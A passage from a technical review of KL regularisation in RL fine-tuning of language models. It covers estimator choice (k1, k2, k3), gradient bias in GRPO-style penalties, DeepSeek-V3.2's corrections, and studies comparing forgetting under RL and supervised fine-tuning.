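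Kaddour's own method reweights the rollout policy's probabilities by the exponential of each answer's score, then trains the policy to match the result. This is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, applied to the sampled answers, with the rollout policy, a recent copy of the model, as the reference. The method had an error of 7.4 per cent at length 10, but the error exceeded 99 per cent when the rollout probabilities were removed from its target, so staying near the rollout policy was essential on this task. Kaddour also compared the method with GRPO on language models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, but did not repeat the test of removing GRPO's penalty, so we don't know whether the collapse would occur at that size.

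### Stability and forgetting in larger models

Two other teams did see pretrained models collapse without a penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training on spatial questions about videos and images easily collapsed at $\beta = 0$, but a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. The team thought the cause might be specific to the task.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) suggests a cause of instability that could affect many runs. Developers usually generate answers with faster software than they use for training, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In a test on Ling-2.5-flash-Base, this gap grew until the reward crashed when there was no KL penalty, but the gap and the reward both remained stable with one. A team whose two programs agree closely may never encounter the problem, which could be one reason experience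 with $\beta = 0$ differs so much between projects.

Almost all of these comparisons measured only the skill that the model was learning. *APO* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, also measured other abilities. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, the model without the penalty scored higher at most steps, but its score later began to fall while the other model's was still rising. On general benchmarks, the model with the penalty scored higher throughout. *APO* attributes the late decline to forgetting. The result suggests that a short test of reasoning alone can make $\beta = 0$ look better than it is. But the model with the penalty had also learned less of the new skill for most of the run, so its higher general scores may partly reflect slower learning rather than better protection against forgetting.

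## Correcting how the penalty is estimated, 2020–2025

Researchers who compare training with and without a KL penalty usually assume that the penalty in the code is the one in the objective. In 2025, several groups showed that it often isn't. GRPO's penalty, for example, estimates reverse KL, but training on it moves the policy as a forward KL penalty would. The problem began when programmers used a good method of measuring KL for a different task, training models.

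### Three estimators of the same quantity

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, far too many for an exact calculation of KL. Training code instead samples responses from the trained policy and averages a quantity that depends only on the two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post, compared three such quantities. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, they are

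$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The first, $k_1$, is the log-ratio that Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the reward. Its average is exactly the reverse KL, but individual values are often negative, so the estimate is noisy. The second, $k_2$, is never negative and usually less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. The third, $k_3$, which GRPO uses, adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$. Because $r$ averages 1 over samples from the trained policy, this cancels some of the noise without changing the average.

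Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with a KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent of the true value would require about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and 200 with $k_3$. At a KL of 0.5, $k_3$ was only slightly less noisy than $k_1$, and $k_2$ had a bias of 25 per cent.

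If a token has two possible values, and the trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the reference gives each 0.5, the true reverse KL is 0.368.

| Estimator | If the first value is sampled | If the second is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

Here $k_3$ is about as noisy as $k_1$, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.66 respectively. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that $k_3$ works well when the two distributions are close, but that its variance can be infinite when they differ greatly in the tails. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes reducing the noise by Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact average.

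### Why a correct value can give the wrong gradient

Schulman's post is about measuring KL, which he noted often serves only as a diagnostic in RL. A penalty also has to change the weights in the right direction, so what matters is its gradient. The weights affect the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways, because they change both the value of $k$ for a given sample and how often each sample occurs. The gradient therefore has two terms:

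$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$$

Adding $k$ to the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed. Subtracting $k$ from the reward gives only the second, because the policy gradient treats rewards as constants. Either method gives the full gradient only when the missing term is zero.

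In the example, let a single logit $\theta$ control the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of the first value. The true gradient of the reverse KL is $p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.09 \times 2.197 = 0.198$. It is positive, so minimising the KL lowers $p$ from 0.9 towards the reference's 0.5. The estimators give these average gradients:

| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
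| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| $k_3$ | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty's gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero. The reference policy drops out because its log-probability does not depend on $\theta$. The computed KL value is correct, but the penalty adds only noise to training. $k_2$ gives the wrong KL value, but its derivative is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to the true gradient.

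With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient is 0.4, which is exactly the gradient of the forward KL. With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign in this example and pushes the policy further from the reference. $k_3$ is large for any token whose probability has changed a lot, whether up or down, so subtracting it from the reward discourages the second value, which the policy already produces too rarely.

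In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, published in June, Tang and Munos (2025) worked out what each estimator does in the loss. They found the mistake of differentiating the estimate in open-source RL code and in the published pseudocode of GRPO. They also showed how accidental GRPO's penalty is. Schulman's correction works with any multiple of $r-1$, because $k_1 + \lambda(r-1)$ has the right average for every $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ was only supposed to reduce noise, but in the loss it sets the strength of the whole penalty, because the gradient is $\lambda$ times that of the forward KL. In the example, $\lambda = 0$ gives no penalty and $\lambda = 2$ gives a gradient of 0.8.

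### What GRPO's penalty does instead

Once there is a reward, forward and reverse penalties have different optima. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under a forward penalty as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c - r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies this to the earlier problem that the reference policy answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

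| $\beta$ | Correct at the optimum, reverse KL | Correct at the optimum, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |

Forward KL lets the policy improve more than reverse KL does when the penalty is strong, but with a weak penalty it leaves 9 per cent of answers wrong, and reverse KL would eliminate almost all of these errors.

The same difference appears in the weight on each sampled token. The correct gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while using $k_3$ in the loss multiplies it by $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. These weights are 6.9 and 0.999 for a token that is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and −6.9 and −999 for one that is 1,000 times less likely. GRPO's penalty is therefore weak against text that the reference would be very unlikely to generate, and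 it occasionally produces a very large gradient when the policy samples a token that has become far less likely than under the reference.

The effect of this error depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with $\beta = 0.001$. At equal KL, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one on the smaller model's own responses. The two policies started far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL while $k_3$ made little progress. An error that becomes important in long runs may therefore go unnoticed in short or strongly regularised ones.

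### One token or the whole response

The calculations so far treat a response as a single choice, but a response is a sequence, and an early token affects the KL of everything after it. Suppose the first token has two equally likely values under both policies, and the KL of the rest of the response is 0 after the first value and 2 nats after the second. The KL of the whole response is then 1 nat, and the policy could lower it by choosing the first value more often. The gradient with respect to the first token's logit is 0.5. A penalty computed separately for each token gives the first token a gradient of zero, because both policies assign it the same probability.

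The correct gradient for the whole response therefore multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

A token-level loss keeps only the term $s = t$. In Tang and Munos's experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model, including the later terms reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss did, and lowering the noise of the sequence-level gradient sped up the reduction further.

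This explains much of the disagreement about which estimator to use. Kezhao Liu and colleagues recommend either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_2$ in the loss, and prove that the two have the same expected gradient when the samples come from the current policy. But their proof treats the whole response as one action, so it holds only if the code sums the log-ratios of all tokens before squaring. If the code squares each token's log-ratio separately, as a token-level loss does, each token's gradient omits the log-ratios of later tokens and the equivalence fails. Liu and colleagues also note that NVIDIA's ProRL uses $k_2$ in the loss, so at least one of the projects that found the penalty helpful did not use GRPO's version.

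Another reason to avoid $k_3$ is that the probability ratio it uses can become very large over a whole response. If a 200-token response has a log-probability 0.05 lower per token under the policy than under the reference, each token's ratio is only 1.05, but the ratio for the response is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) had to work with whole responses in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* because diffusion language models generate tokens in no fixed order and so have no simple next-token probabilities. When they trained such a model to solve Sudoku puzzles, the reward rose steadily with $k_2$, stagnated with $k_3$, and collapsed to zero midway through training with $k_1$.

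The correct sequence-level gradient also has a drawback, because the later terms bring back the accumulating penalty that DeepSeek suspected of keeping answers short. A token-level loss gives the wrong gradient for the stated objective, but it may suit developers who want long reasoning.

### Four versions compared in training

In December 2025, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues published the most systematic test, *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss, at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every update used five fresh answers per problem, and the baseline for each answer was the average reward of the other four. The initial model was the reference.

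| Version | Gradient for the whole response | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Wrong, close to forward KL for each token | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the Llama runs were unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs without a penalty, as the theory predicts. The collapse with $k_3$ in the reward fits its wrong sign in the two-value example, although Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.

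They compared the two stable versions on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training did not include. The correct version scored higher on every test with both models. The table gives its average gain as a percentage of the score with $k_3$ in the loss, so a gain of 19 per cent would raise a score of 50 to 59.5.

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
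|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B ($\beta = 0.05$) | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A smaller experiment supports the view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. On Qwen, with $\beta = 0.1$, Shah and colleagues put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for $k_3$ as well. Using $k_3$ in both places gave the best science scores, and using $k_1$ in the reward gave the best mathematics scores. Every version with a correct gradient scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss alone.

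These comparisons use equal values of $\beta$ but do not control for drift. In the two-value example, $k_3$ in the loss gives a gradient twice as large as the correct one at the same $\beta$, and Shah and colleagues found that a higher $\beta$ lowered scores with both stable versions. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a weaker penalty rather than a better one. Tang and Munos compared runs at equal KL and found almost no difference, although their coefficient was a fiftieth of the smallest one here. The two versions also differ in two ways at once, since $k_3$ in the loss follows the other direction of KL and ignores later tokens. Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and entropy during training, but these measurements did not explain the gap.

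A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best without a KL term on a task of predicting the inputs or outputs of short programs, so the results do not show that a correct penalty is better than none.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where some computers generate answers while others update the weights, so the answers come from older copies of the policy. None of the four versions has a correct gradient in this setting. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with $\beta = 0.005$. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, but unstable with the other two versions and without a penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and $k_1$ in the reward again scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss on all the tests.

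### The conflict with GRPO's normalisation

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) went back to subtracting $k_1$ from the reward in GRPO. Training collapsed on all three Qwen3 base models they tried.

They trace the problem to GRPO's division by the spread of the group's rewards. When all eight answers to a problem are correct, their rewards differ only by the penalties. Dividing by the spread turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages, whatever the value of $\beta$, whereas every advantage would be zero if the reward contained no penalty. Shah and colleagues subtracted an average without dividing by the spread, both in their main experiment and in asynchronous training, where they used Dr. GRPO. This probably explains why $k_1$ in the reward worked for them.

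Yao and colleagues instead calculate GRPO's advantage from the task reward alone, then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This restores the later terms without changing the normalisation, and takes about ten lines of code. The table gives pass@16 on the 2025 AIME, which is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct.

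| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 7.2 | 22.3 | 21.0 |
| GRPO without KL | 16.8 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| GRPO with KL in the loss | 18.3 | 50.9 | 22.0 |
| Later log-ratios added to the advantage | 20.3 | 42.2 | 45.2 |

The new method did much better on the largest model but worse than an ordinary token-level loss on the middle-sized one, so a gradient closer to the intended objective did not reliably give a better model.

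### DeepSeek-V3.2's corrections

DeepSeek kept the penalty in the loss and corrected it there. After the first gradient step on a batch, the sampled tokens come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page of documentation for programmers, includes the warning that $k_3$ then no longer estimates either direction of KL. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample by how much more or less likely it is under the current policy. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applies this to the penalty:

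$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

The weight corrects for old samples, but it also repairs the gradient on fresh ones. With $w$ for $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the derivative is

$$w\,k_3\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta + w\,(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = w\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

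The first term comes from differentiating the weight and is the sampling term that an ordinary loss lacks. In the two-value example it contributes −0.202, which brings 0.4 down to the correct 0.198. The ratio $r$ cancels, which removes the very large weights on tokens to which the policy now gives almost no probability. According to DeepSeek, those weights cause noisy updates that accumulate, degrade the model's samples and make training unstable.

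Zhang, Liu and colleagues had already published the same formula in May 2025, in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, where they pointed out that GRPO's penalty lacked this weight. Their training method beat DAPO by up to 6 points on AIME problems, but it also changed the clipping and regularly updated the reference, so the gain does not measure the effect of the correction alone.

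DeepSeek's formula is correct for each token but leaves out that token's effect on later ones. It also corrects only for the probability of the current token, not that of the text before it. A weight for the whole response would be the product of all the token ratios, so 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each would give a weight of about 21,000. Shah and colleagues explain that sequence-level corrections are hard to use on long answers because such large weights make the estimate noisy.

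DeepSeek added a second safeguard against old samples, called off-policy sequence masking. It removes an answer from the reward part of the objective if the answer has a negative advantage and

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold that the developers choose. If every token in a wrong answer has become half as likely since the model wrote it, the left side is 0.69. The reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. PPO's clipping acts on single tokens, whereas the mask drops the whole answer, though the KL penalty on that answer remains. The values of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ come directly from the software that generated the answers, so the test also catches mismatches between generation and training software, which *Ring-Zero*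 linked to reward crashes. DeepSeek found that the mask stabilised some runs that were otherwise unstable.

Even with the corrected estimate, DeepSeek found that different domains needed different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none could give better results. Faulty gradients therefore can't fully explain why teams such as DAPO's did well without a KL term. In some domains, staying close to the reference model limits what the model can learn, even when the code applies the penalty correctly.

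## Why reinforcement learning was found to forget less than supervised training, 2025

By 2025, many developers were training reasoning models with a weak KL penalty or none, so these models had little explicit protection against forgetting. Several research groups compared RL with SFT that year and found that RL damaged old abilities much less, even without a penalty. Some attributed this to the RL update itself, while others attributed it to the data, because RL trains on text the model already tends to write.

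### Early explanations based on the RL update

The first widely cited comparison measured generalisation, not forgetting. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and the model steered by compass directions. The test prompts stated new rules, under which these cards counted as 11, 12 and 13 and the model steered with commands such as "left" and "slightly right". The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

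| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL and SFT started from the same model and used the same amount of compute. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 is also forgetting, because the starting model could already steer with relative directions.

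Chu and colleagues credited outcome-based RL, but they did not isolate what made the difference. Their RL also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker, which most RL on language models does not. With one round of checking, the score on the changed card rules rose by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten rounds. RL also depended on its starting point. Without SFT first, the base model wrote long, unstructured answers that the checker could not extract anything from, and training failed. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the changed rules. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) later focused on the training data and proposed narrowing the gap between the two methods by filtering the SFT examples.

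Lai, Zhao and colleagues (July 2025) measured forgetting directly in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Besides GRPO, they tried RLOO, whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers in the group, and ReMax, whose baseline is the reward of the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most likely token. In the table, forgetting is the average difference between a task's final accuracy and its best accuracy during the sequence. MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, was not part of the training.

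| Training | Final accuracy, seven tasks | Forgetting | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 47.5 |
| SFT | 54.0 | −10.4 | 30.6 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | −2.3 | 48.3 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | −2.1 | 45.1 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | −3.8 | 35.4 |
| SFT on all tasks at once | 62.9 | – | 33.2 |

SFT damaged general knowledge even when the model learned all seven tasks together, so the damage did not come only from learning them in sequence. But ReMax also lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, so RL did not always protect general abilities. Some of GRPO's better retention may come from learning less of the new tasks. The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times that of the RL runs, and SFT reached 62.2 per cent on questions about medical images, while GRPO reached only 41.3 per cent.

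Lai and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$, explained GRPO's low forgetting. Final accuracy on the seven tasks was 60.0 with the penalty and 59.5 without it, and they concluded that the penalty was not the main cause. However, training without it was unstable on the last three tasks and needed several restarts. The penalty also protected at least one general ability. On a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the score was 86.6 before training, 88.5 after training with the penalty, and 74.2 after training without it.

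Their own explanation is a theorem about the size of a single update. Let $F$ be the Fisher information on the old tasks, the matrix whose diagonal EWC uses. They define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as $g^\top F g$, which is large when the update changes weights that matter for the old tasks. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_{\text{RL}}^\top F\, g_{\text{RL}}\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r)\; g_{\text{SFT}}^\top F\, g_{\text{SFT}} + \mathcal{E}$$

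where the error term $\mathcal{E}$ is small if the policy is already reasonably accurate. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the answers are correct. The risk grows with the square of the update, so a quarter of the risk corresponds to a step half as long.

This is a weak explanation. Apart from the error term $\mathcal{E}$, the theorem gives RL the same benefit that SFT would get from a lower learning rate. The variance enters because RL multiplies each response's gradient by the advantage, whose average square is the variance of the reward. Any effect of training on the model's own responses instead of someone else's is part of $\mathcal{E}$. The theorem also does not fit GRPO, which divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the reward. The average square is then 1, so the variance drops out, yet GRPO forgot about as little as RLOO,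 which skips this division.

### RL's Razor

In September, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made a fairer comparison in *RL's Razor*. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 instruct model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For SFT they collected correct answers written by DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and by GPT-4o in chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

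The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and plotted each model's old-task score against its new-task score. Then they fitted a curve to the models with the best trade-offs. As new-task scores rose, old-task scores stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss of old ability. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some old ability at moderate new-task scores but lost it rapidly at high ones. SFT's trade-off in chemistry was much the same for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a model to pick up a can with a simulated robot arm, tested whether it could still open and close drawers, and found the same difference between RL and SFT.

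The curves rule out the objection that RL forgot less only because it had learned less. SFT's apparent forgetting could still have been just a change in answer format, so the team also compared how the models represented random paragraphs from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 means that the paragraphs have the same neighbours as in the original model, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56, which shows that SFT had changed more than the answer format. However, R1's long chains of reasoning look very different from a small Qwen model's answers, so the mathematics result only shows the effect of SFT with a distant teacher. SFT with a closer teacher might do less damage.

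### Forward KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. This required hundreds of runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, even or odd. If the image shows a 4, then 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different policies can therefore be perfect, as in most tasks for language models.

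The team first trained the network on a few hundred pictures each of digits and clothing, with the digit labels drawn at random from all correct answers. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. RL rewarded any correct answer, while SFT used one arbitrary set of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

The choice of labels can affect how far training moves a network from its starting point. Suppose the network, shown a picture of an even digit, gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. A policy that gives each even digit 0.2 is always right and has a reverse KL of 0.105 nats from the starting network. Always answering 0 is also right, but the reverse KL rises to 1.715 nats because the other four correct answers get no probability.

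The team collected about 500 models per method, including checkpoints saved during training. When they plotted forgetting against forward KL, the models from RL and SFT fell on a single curve. Two different sets of SFT labels gave different trade-offs between scores on the old and new tasks but the same relation between KL and forgetting. The forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{trained})$, measured on the new task, so calculating it requires no data from the old tasks. The table lists several candidate predictors with their $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

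| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted change in weights | 0.58 |
| Largest change in any direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Squared (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Change in activations (L1) | 0.52 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted change is close to the quantity that EWC penalises and that Lai and colleagues based their theorem on. It was a much weaker predictor of forgetting than KL in either direction. Forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better than reverse KL.

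The team also tested whether RL forgets less because it changes only a small part of the weights. The changes they observed were sparse because of the number format. The 16-bit format common in training, bfloat16, stores so few digits that very small changes to a weight are lost to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the changes were no longer sparse, and the models performed identically.

For the language models, a quadratic function of forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They say nobody yet knows why a large shift on the new task harms performance on old ones.

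### The advantage of on-policy data

This correlation could have another cause, so the team tested it by changing the SFT labels. For each digit, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the wrong answers and rescaled the rest. Labels drawn from this distribution require the least drift of any correct labels. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than RL and gave the best trade-off in the experiment. The forgetting therefore came from the choice of labels rather than from the SFT algorithm.

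Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own current responses and lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Source of responses | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| A fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the current model and trains on the correct ones, as SFT would. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference policy, and the wrong answers it trained on came from another model. GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE preserved old abilities and drifted little, while SFT and SimPO drifted further and forgot more. The amount of forgetting depended on whether the training responses came from the current model, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

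Shenfeld and colleagues present this as evidence against Lai and colleagues, whose explanation they describe as learning from negative examples. Lai's theorem is about the variance of the reward, but the test still counts against it. In 1–0 REINFORCE, the average square of the factor multiplying each gradient is the success rate, which approaches 1 as the model improves. By the theorem's logic, the protection against forgetting should then vanish, but the method still forgot little.

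The name *RL's Razor* refers to a theorem about which of the many perfect policies RL will find. If $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always correct, $\Pi$ the set that the model can represent, and $\pi_0$ the starting policy, policy gradient training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,P^*\cap\,\Pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The proof treats RL as two alternating steps. The first samples answers from the current policy and discards the wrong ones. This leaves the always-correct distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the current policy. If the policy is right with probability $p$, that KL is $-\ln p$, or 2.30 nats at 10 per cent. The second step fits the policy to this distribution. If the model could represent every distribution, the process would end at the starting policy restricted to correct answers. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient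 $\beta$ approaches the same distribution as $\beta$ goes to zero, so RL would find the nearest solution even without a KL penalty.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It covers a finite set of responses, a reward of 0 or 1, and what the authors call a convex family of policies. The full proof requires an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. The authors concede in the appendix that neural networks generally do not form such a family. The proof also assumes that every policy in the family gives every response a nonzero probability. Such a policy cannot always be correct if wrong responses exist, so the result can hold only as a limit.

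The proof also assumes that in the second step the policy fits the filtered distribution exactly or nearly so, whereas real training takes one small gradient step. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, wrong answers share the other 0.5, and each answer has its own logit. The expected policy gradient raises the first logit by 0.20 and the second by 0.05 per unit of learning rate. The odds between the two correct answers start at 4 to 1 and keep growing, while the theorem's solution would leave them unchanged. RL can therefore end up further from its starting point than the nearest perfect policy is, because it concentrates on answers that were already likely. Entropy collapsed this way in DAPO's early runs. The theorem helps explain why RL stays fairly close to its starting point, but it does not prove that RL finds the closest solution.

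### Retaining by Doing

A month after *RL's Razor*, a Princeton group reported similar results for more models in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, which were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the number puzzle Countdown. They then tested each trained model on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT answers, and the team kept only the correct ones. The table gives the results for the larger model in each family. A negative drop means the other abilities improved.

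| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

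In three of the six rows, GRPO learned more than SFT and still forgot almost nothing, so slower learning can't explain its advantage there. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6 per cent to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0 per cent after RL. A fall to exactly zero suggests the model had stopped answering ordinary requests in a usable form, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

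Chen and colleagues normally ran GRPO with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. When they set $\beta$ to zero, gains and drops stayed about the same for every model and task except the Llama models trained on instructions, where the penalty helped. They also replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which uses the raw reward without a baseline. Forgetting stayed low in most cases, but the models learned much less. On Countdown, the larger Llama model gained 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 with GRPO. Calculating an advantage therefore mainly helps a model learn, and a model can keep its old abilities without it.

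### Forward and reverse KL to a target

These results seem to contradict a common intuition about the two directions of KL. Here, both directions compare the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ with an ideal policy $\pi^*$ that performs the new task and retains the old abilities, rather than with the reference policy. SFT would minimise the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, if its data came from $\pi^*$. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where the reward and the reference policy define $\pi^*$. Forward KL is called mode-covering because it punishes omissions much more heavily than reverse KL, which is called mode-seeking. One would therefore expect SFT to retain old behaviour and RL to abandon it.

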